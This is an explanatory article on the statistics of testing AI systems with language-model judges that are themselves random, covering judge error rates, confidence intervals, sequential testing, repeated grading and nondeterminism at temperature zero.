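# Testing with Language-Model Judges That Are Themselves Random

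## What is random when a language model grades another system

In LLM-as-a-judge evaluation, one large language model (LLM), the judge, grades the output of another AI system, such as a chatbot or an agent that uses software tools over many steps. The judge reads an output together with grading instructions and returns a verdict, which can be a score, a preference between two answers or, in the simplest case, pass or fail. The tester then reports the share of passes. That share is an estimate, and it has more sources of randomness than a multiple-choice test score because the judge can give different verdicts on the same output from one call to the next.

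### Why models took over the grading

Using language models as judges spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared model verdicts with human ones. MT-Bench is a set of 80 multi-turn questions, such as a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii followed by an instruction to start every sentence with the letter A. Most of the questions have no single right answer, so rule-based programs struggle to grade them. Metrics that count the words an answer shares with a reference text do no better, because a good answer can use entirely different words. Humans can grade the answers but are slow and expensive. GPT-4, the strongest judge in the study, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

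Testers still use exact checks where a program can verify the result. A test suite can show whether an agent fixed a bug, and a database query can show whether it booked a flight. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide from the AI company Anthropic, recommends code-based graders for such cases and model-based graders for matters like tone or the quality of an explanation. It lists non-determinism and the need for calibration against humans among the weaknesses of model-based graders. These are separate problems, although testers often call both "judge noise".

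### Three draws behind one verdict

A single graded test of a customer-support agent involves three random draws. First, the tester draws an item, such as a message from a customer who wants a refund after the return period has ended. Second, the agent writes its answer by sampling short pieces of text, one after another, from a probability distribution, so the same message may get a clear and polite refusal on one run and an unauthorised refund on the next. Third, the judge reads the answer and samples its own text, ending in "pass" or "fail". The composed process is the whole path from item to verdict.

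*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the law of total variance to split the variance of a score into the variance between items, which differ in difficulty, and the average variance within an item, which arises because the system answers differently each time (generation noise). Suppose the support agent answers well 95% of the time on half the items and 65% of the time on the other half, for an average of 0.80. The variance between items is 0.15², or 0.0225, and the average variance within an item is 0.1375. They add up to 0.16, the variance of a coin flip that lands "good" with probability 0.80. A tester who draws a new item for every output can therefore treat the outputs as flips of this coin and ignore how difficulty varies, if the aim is to learn how the agent would do on further items of the same kind.

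The judge adds randomness of its own. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, defines a judge trial as a stochastic mapping from the question, the answers, the grading prompt and the judge's settings to a verdict, so the same inputs can produce different verdicts. Testers commonly set the judge's temperature, which controls how widely a model samples, to zero, but this does not make the verdict fully predictable. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, still found judges changing their verdicts on identical inputs, at rates between 0.13% and about 10% depending on the judge.

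*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) formally models the item and the output as random variables, the correct grade as a fixed function of the two, and the judge's verdict as a probabilistic function of the two. Once the output exists, whether it deserves to pass is settled, but the judge's verdict can still vary. This is an idealisation, since the human graders in the MT-Bench study often disagreed with each other. "Deserves to pass" therefore has to mean "would pass under an agreed reference standard", such as a panel of experts with a rule for resolving disputes.

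### From the true pass rate to the judged pass rate

The true pass rate, θ, is the share of the system's outputs that would pass under the reference standard. The judged pass rate, p, is the probability that the judge passes a randomly drawn output from the system. The judge's sensitivity, q1, is the probability that it passes an output that should pass, and its specificity, q0, is the probability that it fails an output that should fail.

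A pass can come about in two ways. The system may produce a good output, with probability θ, which the judge then passes with probability q1. Or the system may produce a bad output, with probability 1 − θ, which the judge wrongly passes with probability 1 − q0. Adding the two routes gives

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0).

Suppose a system has a true pass rate of 0.80 and its judge has sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70. Good outputs contribute 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 to the judged pass rate p, and bad ones contribute 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, so p = 0.78. The judge wrongly fails 8% of all outputs and wrongly passes 6%, but these errors nearly cancel, so p is only two percentage points below the true pass rate.

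The judge's errors nearly cancel here only because of this system's true pass rate. If a weaker system has a true pass rate of 0.50 and the judge's error rates stay the same, p = 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. That score is ten points too high, whereas the earlier one was two points too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two error rates and shows that the errors cancel exactly when the true pass rate is (1 − q0)/(2 − q0 − q1), here 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The judge overrates systems below 0.75 and underrates systems above it.

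Rearranging the equation shows why:

p = (q1 + q0 − 1)·θ + (1 − q0).

This is a straight line in θ. Its slope, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is Youden's J, which equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts carry no information. In the example J is 0.60, so a real improvement of ten points raises the judge's score by six. The judge's scores put the two systems above in the right order but only 18 points apart, when the true difference is 30.

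A judge's rate of agreement with humans, the figure usually reported, hides these effects because it combines the two kinds of error into one number. The judge in the example agrees with the reference standard on 86% of the stronger system's outputs (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.70) and on 80% of the weaker system's. The rates differ only because the two systems produce different mixes of good and bad outputs. An agreement rate of "over 80%" is therefore of little use for judging how far a particular pass rate is from the truth, or in which direction.

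### What a confidence interval covers

Suppose the tester collects 1,000 outputs, each from a newly drawn item, and the judge grades each one once and passes 780. The textbook 95% confidence interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share of passes and n is the number of verdicts. Here the interval is 0.754 to 0.806. The Wilson interval, which works better in small samples, is almost the same, at 0.753 to 0.805.

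The 95% means that if testers repeated the whole exercise many times, with new items, new outputs and new verdicts, about 95% of their intervals would contain p, the underlying judged pass rate. This share is the interval's coverage. The guarantee does not extend to θ.

How often the interval contains θ depends on the distortion and the sample size. In the running example, p is 0.78 and θ is 0.80, so about two thirds of the intervals from 1,000 verdicts would contain 0.80. With 10,000 verdicts, the intervals narrow around 0.78, and only about one in 500 would contain 0.80. More data therefore makes the interval less likely to contain θ, though it remains a good guide to p. For the weaker system, where p is ten points from the true rate of 0.50, almost no intervals would contain the true rate even with 1,000 verdicts.

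Lee and colleagues found the same pattern by simulation. They tried 21 true pass rates from 0 to 1, drew 1,000 judged outputs for each, and repeated this 10,000 times. The uncorrected interval almost never contained θ, except at a few values of θ. By the equation above, those values must be near the crossing at 0.75.

### Two judges with the same error rates

Everything so far applies whether or not the judge's mistakes are random, because sensitivity is an average over good outputs, and very different judges can have the same average.

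A hypothetical Judge A rejects any given good output on 10% of calls and passes any given bad output on 30% of calls. Judge B, also hypothetical, always returns the same verdict on the same output. It rejects a fixed 10% of the good outputs, perhaps those that decline a request very bluntly, and passes a fixed 30% of the bad ones. Both judges have sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70, but Judge A's mistakes are all judge noise, while Judge B's are all repeatable judge error.

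Suppose each judge grades 1,000 fresh outputs, each output once. A good output has a 0.10 probability of failing under either judge. Judge A fails it when that call happens to err, and Judge B fails it when it belongs to the tenth of good outputs that Judge B gets wrong. Each verdict is an independent pass with probability 0.78, so the number of passes follows the same binomial distribution for both judges, and nobody could tell from the count which one did the grading.

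The variance of a single verdict, 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.1716, is also the same for both judges, but its sources differ. Under Judge A, 0.114 comes from the judge's own draw and 0.0576 from the difference between good and bad outputs. Under Judge B, all of it comes from which output the system happened to produce. A tester who wants an interval for p doesn't need to know this split, because the ordinary formula is right for both judges.

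The difference between the judges appears when the tester has them grade the same output again. Judge A would give conflicting verdicts on 18% of good outputs in two calls (2 × 0.10 × 0.90), and a majority vote over three calls would cut its wrongful rejections from 10% to 2.8%. Judge B would repeat every verdict, so its wrongful rejections would stay at 10% regardless of the number of calls.

Consistency is thus not evidence of accuracy. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) note that a model that is consistently wrong is still reliable in the statistical sense. They also warn of "fixed randomness", in which a tester fixes the judge's settings to make a verdict reproducible, but the verdict is still one sample from the judge's distribution. Fixing Judge A's random numbers would in effect turn it into Judge B and make one set of accidental mistakes permanent.

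Real judges fall between the two extremes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled the same judges repeatedly on one benchmark and estimated how correlated their errors were across samples, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means the same errors every time. The estimates ranged from 0.66 to 0.97, a good deal closer to Judge B.

### Which quantity, and which sources of chance

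A tester who writes "78%, plus or minus 2.6 points" has made two choices, often without noticing. The first is whether the figure describes how often the system satisfies this judge (p) or how often it does good work (θ). The second is whether it describes only the items in the test or a wider population of similar items. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, which concerns a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the broader population those questions represent. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also allow for the choice of questions, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

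The other choice is what to count as chance. Anand (2026) points out in *Ask Which, Not How Good* that established methods for putting error bars on benchmark scores account for the sampling of items and the generation of answers, but not for the judge. When the tester runs the judge anew on every fresh output, the interval automatically includes the judge's variation from call to call, as the example showed. It does not include variation due to the choice of judge model or the wording of the grading prompt, because both stay the same throughout the test. If the tester uses a human-graded sample to estimate the judge's error rates, the estimates also depend on which outputs happen to be in that sample. Suppose humans and the judge both grade 200 further outputs from the same system, as a calibration set. About 160 will be good and 40 bad, so the estimate of specificity is based on about 40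 outputs, and a judge whose true specificity is 0.70 could easily score 0.60 or 0.80 on them.

Four approaches to judge noise differ in which quantity a confidence statement should be about and which sources of chance it should include. One is to accept p as the target and treat the system and judge as a single random process, as *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) does. A second is to try to make the judge less random before counting its verdicts. A third is to estimate θ, using human labels to correct the verdicts. A fourth is to have the interval also reflect the choice of prompt, judge model and other settings.

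## The case for testing system and judge as one process

Software engineers call a test flaky if it can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. They usually treat flakiness as a defect and try to remove it. They cannot remove it from tests of an AI agent, because the agent samples its output. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, therefore call for "distributional assertions", which are conditions on an agent's behavior over repeated runs, such as "passes at least 90% of the time".

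Once a tester has accepted a condition of that kind, a random judge is one more random step between the item and the verdict. The tester can run the whole sequence many times and count how often it ends in a pass. This requires no human labels or theory of the judge's mistakes. Standard statistics apply if each verdict comes from a new output and a new call to the judge.

### One fresh output, one fresh verdict

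Take again the customer who asks for a refund after the return period has ended, and suppose that the agent has only three ways to answer. On 70% of runs it refuses politely, and the judge passes that answer on 95% of calls. On 20% of runs it refuses curtly, and the judge passes that on 60% of calls. On the remaining 10% it grants an unauthorised refund, which the judge wrongly passes on 30% of calls. The probability that one run ends in a pass is

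0.70 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.815.

In general, for an item x,

p(x) = Σ P(y | x) · g(x, y),

where the sum runs over every output y that the system might produce, P(y | x) is the chance that it produces y, and g(x, y) is the chance that the judge passes y. A real agent can write far too many different answers for anyone to list them, but nobody has to. Running the agent once and the judge once produces a pass with probability exactly p(x). If the tester also draws the item at random, the probability of a pass is the average of p(x) over items, which is the judged pass rate p.

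Each verdict is then a Bernoulli trial, a yes-or-no trial with one fixed probability of passing. The number of passes in n independent trials follows a binomial distribution.

The ordinary interval for p already includes the judge's noise, as Judges A and B illustrated in the previous section. This holds for any judge. If V is the verdict, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, then V² = V, so the variance of V is p − p², or p(1 − p), however the judge reaches its verdict. An erratic judge can affect this variance only by changing p. A tester who widens the ordinary interval to allow for the judge's inconsistency therefore counts the same noise twice.

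### Three sources in one variance

The total p(1 − p) can still be taken apart. Once the output exists, the verdict is a coin flip with probability g of a pass, so its variance is g(1 − g). The average of this quantity over all outputs is the judge noise. What remains is the variance of g itself from one output to another. The law of total variance, which the previous section used to separate items from generations, splits this remainder into the variation of g among outputs for the same item and the variation of p(x) among items:

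p(1 − p) = Var[p(x)] + E[Var(g | x)] + E[g(1 − g)].

The three terms are item variation, the generation noise that reaches the verdict, and judge noise. The support agent from the previous section, for example, answers well 95% of the time on half the items and 65% on the other half. With sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70, p(x) is 0.87 on the easy items and 0.69 on the hard ones. As before, Judge A makes its mistakes independently on each call, while Judge B repeats the same ones. In this example, Judge B fails good outputs at the same rate on easy and hard items, and it also passes bad outputs at the same rate on both.

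| Source of variance | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Item variation | 0.0081 | 0.0081 |
| Generation noise | 0.0495 | 0.1635 |
| Judge noise | 0.1140 | 0 |
| Total, p(1 − p) | 0.1716 | 0.1716 |

Two thirds of the variance under Judge A is judge noise. To estimate this share for a real judge, a tester has to run the judge more than once on some outputs and the system more than once on some items.

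*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) reports a split of this type for the 80 questions of MT-Bench. Five models each answered every question ten times, and the same five models graded all the answers on a scale from 1 to 10. For the weakest system, Qwen 2.5 7B, the variance between questions was 1.53 and the generation variance was 0.27. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they were 0.39 and about zero. The residual, which mixes call-to-call judge noise with judges' differing reactions to particular questions and answers, was larger than the generation variance for every system, at 1.49 for Qwen and 0.83 for Claude. As systems become more consistent, more of the remaining randomness in a score is likely to come from the grading. The paper also includes a term for differences in strictness between judges. The three-part split above omits this term because a test with one judge holds the choice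 of judge fixed.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

*AgentAssay* is the fullest statement of the single-process view. Bhardwaj published this technical report in March 2026 with an open-source Python library. The report covers regression testing, which checks whether a change has made a system worse. Its opening example is an agent that routes 93% of tickets to the right department on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider has silently updated the underlying model.

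Bhardwaj defines an evaluator as a function that takes an input and an output and returns 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 if it is not. It may be a fixed rule (such as a keyword search), a behavioural contract that specifies what the agent must do, or a language-model judge. Strictly, a random judge does not fit this definition, because a function always returns the same value for the same arguments. A remark just below the definition resolves this by treating agent and evaluator together as "a single stochastic process". This works because the proof behind the verdicts requires only independent zeros and ones with a common probability, which the combined process produces.

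The tester chooses a threshold, runs n trials and computes the Wilson interval, whose two ends are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the whole interval lies at or above the threshold, the verdict is pass. If the whole interval lies below, the verdict is fail. If the threshold falls inside, the verdict is inconclusive, and the tester needs more trials before deciding. Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and 90% of the trials pass:

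| Trials | Passes | 95% Wilson interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 0.786 to 0.957 | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 0.826 to 0.945 | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 0.851 to 0.934 | Pass |

The last verdict was close, and with 179 passes it would have been inconclusive. An agent whose true judged pass rate is 0.90 would therefore pass a 200-trial test only slightly more than half the time. A conventional test that requires at least 85% of trials to pass would usually have approved the same agent after 50 runs, but it would also often have approved agents just below the threshold.

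The choice of the Wilson interval matters most at high pass rates. If every trial passes, the textbook interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, which wrongly implies certainty. For 22 passes out of 22, the Wilson interval is 85.1% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper about intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), also reports an experiment in which the textbook 95% intervals covered the true value only 92.5% of the time at 100 data points.

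Bhardwaj proves that with a 95% interval, the probability of a pass verdict is at most 5% when the true pass rate is below the threshold. The proof uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is more conservative than Wilson's and contains the true rate at least as often as stated. In practice the risk is nearer 2.5%, because only overestimates of the pass rate produce a false pass.

### Stopping early

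A suite of 50 test scenarios with 100 trials each takes 5,000 agent runs. Bhardwaj puts the price of a complex run on a frontier model at $5 to $15, so a single check of the suite would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Stopping as soon as the answer is clear would reduce that cost, but recomputing the Wilson interval after every batch and stopping at the first pass is unsafe, because each recomputation gives a poor system another chance to pass by luck.

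The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed for industrial quality control, allows for repeated looks at the results. The tester chooses two pass rates to distinguish, such as 0.90 (acceptable) and 0.80 (a regression), and keeps a running score, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the results' probability at 0.80 to their probability at 0.90. Each pass lowers the score by ln(0.90/0.80) = 0.118, and each fail raises it by ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.693. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of failing an acceptable agent and a 10% risk of passing a regressed one, the test ends with a pass when the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25 and with a fail when it rises to ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89.

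Wald's equation gives the average length of the test: the expected final score divided by the expected change per trial.

- If the pass rate is 0.90, the test ends at −2.25 with probability 0.95 and at 2.89 with probability 0.05, so the expected final score is −1.99. The expected change per trial is 0.90 × (−0.118) + 0.10 × 0.693 = −0.0367. The average is about 54 trials.
- If the pass rate is 0.80, the expected final score is 0.10 × (−2.25) + 0.90 × 2.89 = 2.38, and the expected change is 0.0444. The average is again about 54 trials.

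Bhardwaj prints 52 and 34 for these two cases, so the second figure is much too low. The report also wrongly gives 109 trials for the fixed sample in the comparison; its own formula yields 190. A standard one-sided test of 0.90 against 0.80 with the same two risks needs about 102. Compared with that, the sequential test saves a little under half the trials in either case. It saves less if the pass rate lies between 0.80 and 0.90. At about 0.855, the score doesn't tend to move in either direction, and the average number of trials rises to around 80.

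The experiments in *AgentAssay* show a larger saving. Across ten model-scenario pairs, each repeated 25 times, the sequential test stopped after 22 trials, while the fixed test used 100. The reported number of trials never varied because the pass rate was 100% for every model and scenario, so the score took the same downward steps in every repetition. The 78% saving therefore applies to the case where no trial fails.

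For the same reason, the experiment provides no evidence about noisy judges. Every verdict was a pass, so the verdicts had zero variance and the data showed no item variation, generation noise or judge noise. A judge that rejects one good output in ten could not have produced these results. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are still in preparation.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which proposes Bayesian stopping rules for language-model evaluation, distinguishes rules that stop once the evidence favours one hypothesis from rules that stop once an estimate is precise enough. Wald's sequential test is of the first type. The share of passes when it stops is a poor estimate of the pass rate, because a lucky run of passes can end the test. A tester who wants to publish "78%, plus or minus 2.6 points" needs a sample of fixed size or a stopping rule based on precision.

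### What a pass verdict certifies

The theorem about false passes concerns an agent's pass rate "on scenario S with evaluator E". This is the judged pass rate, so the theorem would hold for a very bad judge as well as a good one.

Consider a lenient judge with sensitivity 0.98 and specificity 0.30, so that it passes nearly all good outputs and 70% of bad ones. If the system's true pass rate is 0.80, its judged pass rate is

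0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.784 + 0.140 = 0.924.

Suppose that release requires a pass rate of at least 0.90. The system's true pass rate is 0.80, so it should fail. But more data makes the test more likely to pass it, with the chance of a pass verdict rising from about 16% with 200 trials to about 75% with 1,000 and about 96% with 2,000. None of these verdicts counts as a false pass under the theorem, because the system's judged pass rate, 0.924, is above 0.90. Under this judge, any system with a true pass rate above about 0.71 has a judged rate above 0.90.

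Some language-model judges accept most of the invalid work they grade. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models grade feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts had checked the feedback from six of the models that wrote it. Most of the judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but fewer than 25% of the invalid items. Their overall accuracy still looked good because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. With a judge this lenient, the single-process guarantee would guarantee very little, though one task cannot show how common such lenience is elsewhere.

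Bhardwaj acknowledges that a model-based evaluator "conflates agent quality with evaluator quality" and recommends deterministic checks wherever possible. But the paper's formula for this conflation is wrong. It calculates the pass probability by multiplying the probability that the agent is correct by the probability that the evaluator is correct. This omits cases where the judge passes a bad output, which the previous section's equation includes. Jain and colleagues include both correct and mistaken passes in their model.

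The size of the error depends on whether "evaluator correct" in the formula means sensitivity or overall accuracy. The true pass rate is 0.80 in every row below.

| Judge | Actual judged rate | Product, using sensitivity | Product, using overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.70 | 0.780 | 0.720 | 0.688 |
| Sensitivity 0.98, specificity 0.30 | 0.924 | 0.784 | 0.675 |
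| Passes everything | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.640 |

A lenient judge can make a system look better than it is, but the product can never exceed the true pass rate. A reader who relied on the formula would therefore wrongly conclude that a system which passes is at least as good as its score. This mistake affects how people interpret the result, but not the Wilson interval or the sequential test, since neither uses the formula.

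The judged rate is enough for some uses. If the same judge will screen the agent's answers in service, p is the share of answers that customers will see, which may be exactly what a tester wants to know. Regression testing is a more common case. When one judge grades the old and new versions with the same error rates, the judged difference is the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, so any judge that is better than chance gets the direction right without human labels. Whether the error rates stay the same between versions is an empirical question.

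Even so, a poor judge makes regressions harder to detect. Suppose the true pass rate falls from 0.80 to 0.70, and the tester wants a 90% chance of detecting the fall with a 5% risk of a false alarm. By the sample-size formula in *AgentAssay*, the tester would need 317 trials per version with a perfect judge. With the judge that has sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70, the measured pass rate falls only from 0.78 to 0.72, and the tester needs 888 trials per version. With the lenient judge, the measured rate falls from 0.924 to 0.896, and the tester needs 1,785.

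### Fifty outputs judged ten times

The binomial calculation requires independent trials, and Bhardwaj names several ways they can lose that independence. A provider may cache its responses, so that a second run returns a copy of the first, or update the model partway through a test. Bhardwaj's remedies include keeping test windows short, randomizing the order of trials, and varying the temperature and random seed to defeat caching. Changing the seed is harmless, but changing the temperature changes the system under test, so the pass rate describes a mixture of settings that perhaps nobody intends to deploy.

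A more common violation comes from the tester's own design. Bhardwaj advises averaging over several evaluator runs when the evaluator is a model. Suppose a tester follows this advice, collects 50 outputs from 50 different items and has the judge grade each one ten times. If 390 of the 500 verdicts are passes, entering n = 500 into the textbook formula gives 78% plus or minus 3.6 points. But those 500 verdicts cover only 50 outputs. If the agent happened to produce an unusual number of bad answers among them, regrading will not correct for it.

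Survey statisticians call the factor by which pooling understates the variance the design effect. It equals 1 + (R − 1)ρ, where R is the number of repeats and ρ is the share of a single verdict's variance that the repeats have in common. Judge A makes its mistakes independently on each call, so its repeats share only the variation between items and outputs. That is 0.0576 of a total variance of 0.1716, which gives a ρ of 0.34 and a design effect of 4.0. The 500 verdicts therefore carry as much information as about 124 independent trials, and the correct margin is 7.3 points. Judge B always repeats its verdict, so ρ is 1, the 500 verdicts are equivalent to exactly 50 trials, and the margin is 11.5 points. The pooled interval, nominally 95%, would contain p only about 67% of the time under Judge A and 46% under Judge B. Real judges are closer to Judge B, according to the estimates of Yang,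 Hou and Yang in the previous section.

Pooling repeated measurements of one unit as if they were separate units is an old mistake. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses Hurlbert's term for it, "sacrificial pseudoreplication". *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) warns against it in language-model tests and recommends computing the standard error from each question's average score. The same rule applies to repeated generations and near-duplicate prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all their outputs as one cluster, which reduces one set of 195 prompt identifiers to 75 independent units.

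One remedy that works for almost any score is the cluster bootstrap, which resamples by item. The tester draws 50 items at random with replacement from the original 50, keeping all the outputs and verdicts for each item drawn. The tester computes the pass rate of this sample, repeats the procedure several thousand times and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of the interval. The method needs no separate estimate of judge noise, because random variation in outputs and verdicts already contributes to the differences between the items' average scores. Resampling the items therefore reproduces the variance from items, outputs and verdicts in the right proportions.

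Engineers at the job-search company Indeed compared this method with several alternatives in a simulation of a classifier with a true accuracy of 0.70. With 200 inputs and five runs on each, the item-level intervals contained the true value in 95.2% of 2,000 trials and were 0.059 wide on average. Resampling the runs within each item as well widened the intervals to 0.078 and raised coverage to 98.9%, because it counts the noise within items roughly twice. Keeping only one random run for each resampled item gave intervals 0.127 wide that contained the true value in 100% of trials, a sign that they were far wider than necessary.

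A fifth method first replaced the five runs with their most frequent answer, and its intervals never contained the true value, because a majority vote is a different system with a different accuracy. With two possible answers, if a single call is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three calls is right 78% of the time. Similarly, a tester who takes the majority of ten verdicts on each output is estimating the pass rate under a ten-vote judge, which is a legitimate quantity but not the p of a single call.

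In the simulation, repeated runs on the same input were almost independent (ρ was about 0.025), so simple pooling would have done nearly as well. Item-level methods also need enough items. *GYROval* cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters for the related formulas, which tend to understate the variance when there are fewer. Fifty outputs are therefore barely enough, however many verdicts each one has. How to divide a fixed number of calls between new items and repeats depends on the judge and the relative costs.

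### One task many times, or many tasks once

*AgentAssay* defines its trials as repeated runs of the agent on one input. The interval is therefore for p(x), the judged pass rate on that task, and does not include variation between items. This is the right design for a task that matters in its own right, such as a bank transfer that an agent must carry out correctly every time, but the result is little guide to performance on other tasks. If a tester runs the support agent 1,000 times on one easy refund request, the interval will be about 0.87 ± 0.02, although the judged pass rate over all requests is 0.78.

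Many test suites run each task on a fixed list several times. Suppose the support agent handles 100 tasks, ten times each, with one fresh verdict per output. Pooling the 1,000 verdicts gives a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points. The correct margin is 2.5 points if the tester cares only about these 100 tasks, and 3.1 if the aim is to predict performance on new tasks of the same kind. The three figures are close because these tasks differ little in judged pass rate.

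On some benchmarks, a model's score is much less certain for new problems than for the problems tested. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, with an automatic test suite as the grader. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five. The pooled interval from 495 runs was about half as wide as needed for new problems and about twice as wide as needed for those 99. With intervals that allowed for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were too close to separate. A language-model judge would add its own noise to such data, but the arithmetic of repeated runs would be the same.

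Wang argues that most tests fall under the first reading, because people care about the ability behind the score. One exception is a driving-theory test whose questions are public, since the candidate needs to know only those questions. Repeated runs can remove nearly all the uncertainty in a test like that. Under the first reading, they can't remove the uncertainty that comes from using only 99 problems.

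The rule for combining tasks also affects the verdict. In *AgentAssay*, a suite fails if any scenario fails and passes only if all of them pass. If 50 tasks all have judged pass rates exactly at the threshold, at least one would fail by chance about 72% of the time, so Bhardwaj applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each task as the number of tasks grows. The suite rule and the average can disagree even without chance error. Against a threshold of 0.75, the support agent passes on average, with a judged rate of 0.78, but it fails when tested task by task with enough runs, because its rate on half of the tasks is 0.69.

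## The case for making the judge less random

A tester can try to remove a judge's randomness before counting verdicts by replacing the judge with code, fixing its settings, calling it several times, or calling several judges. These remedies affect the reported pass rate differently, and some leave it as far from the true rate as before.

Where code can check the outcome, using it is the cleanest way to remove the judge's randomness. In the previous section, a support agent answered one refund request with a polite refusal on 70% of runs, a curt refusal on 20% and an unauthorised refund on 10%. The judge passed these answers on 95%, 60% and 30% of calls, for a judged pass rate of 0.815. A database query can detect a refund with certainty. If the tester fails every run with a refund and leaves only the refusals to the judge, the pass rate falls to 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.785. The difference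 of three percentage points consists entirely of unauthorised refunds that the judge had wrongly passed. A model still has to grade the tone of the refusals, because no query can determine whether one is too curt.

### Why temperature zero does not fix the verdict

At temperature 1, a language model samples each token (a short piece of text) in proportion to its probability. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding. In theory, the same input then always produces the same output.

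In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large Qwen model. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the runs produced 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

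The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again, but adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The order changes because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the low-level routines choose how to split up their sums based on the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two tokens with almost equal probabilities. Once one token differs, the rest of the text can too.

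Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sampling process, does not help with this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the randomness of sampling, while removing numerical variation requires "batch-invariant" serving, in which the other requests in the batch do not affect the result. With batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 of the Feynman texts were identical, but processing was slower. On a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of the serving software SGLang later cut the overhead to about 34%. A tester who runs an open-weight judge on rented hardware can accept the slowdown, but commercial judges called over the internet usually don't offer batch-invariant serving.

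### The Japanese institute's grader

In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (June 2026) tested the assumption of determinism on aisev, the Japan AI Safety Institute's evaluation software. The institute released aisev as free software in September 2025 and describes it as a tool for putting the institute's guides to safety evaluation and red teaming into practice (Japan AISI, 2026). A language model does the grading, and the result of such a test can influence whether an organisation deploys a system.

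The assumption failed in two ways. First, the software called its grader without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. On items near the boundary between pass and fail, identical runs gave different verdicts, with disagreement of up to about 50% over 20 runs.

The second level remained after Tamba set the temperature to zero. Across 690 calls to models from two providers, the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed, even with a setting that restricts the model to its top-ranked token. Because these seven items were borderline, the share would be lower across all items in a test, but a close pass-or-fail decision is most likely to depend on borderline items.

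The temperature setting is disappearing. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support it, and Microsoft says that OpenAI's reasoning models on Azure do not accept it. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that the model ignores the parameter, so a tester could request temperature zero, get no error message and wrongly believe the request had worked. Some recent studies don't try to set it; *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) used three judges and an adjudicator with no explicit temperature or seed.

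### What a frozen judge hides

If a tester manages to freeze the judge completely, regrading the same outputs gives the same verdicts every time. This is useful for finding bugs and for making sure that a change in the score comes from the system. But the judge's errors remain, since freezing Judge A in effect turns it into Judge B, and the confidence interval gets no narrower unless p changes.

Greedy decoding often changes p. If the judge answers with a single word, temperature zero makes it pass every output that it would otherwise pass more than half the time and fail the rest. For the refund request (without the database check), it would pass every polite or curt refusal and fail every unauthorised refund. The judged pass rate would rise from 0.815 to 0.90 although the agent had not changed. The true rate is 0.90 if human graders would accept curt refusals and 0.70 if they would reject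 them. In the second case, the temperature-zero judge is further from the true rate than the random one was. The effect is harder to predict for a judge that writes out its reasoning first, because greedy decoding follows only one line of reasoning, which may not lead to the judge's most common verdict.

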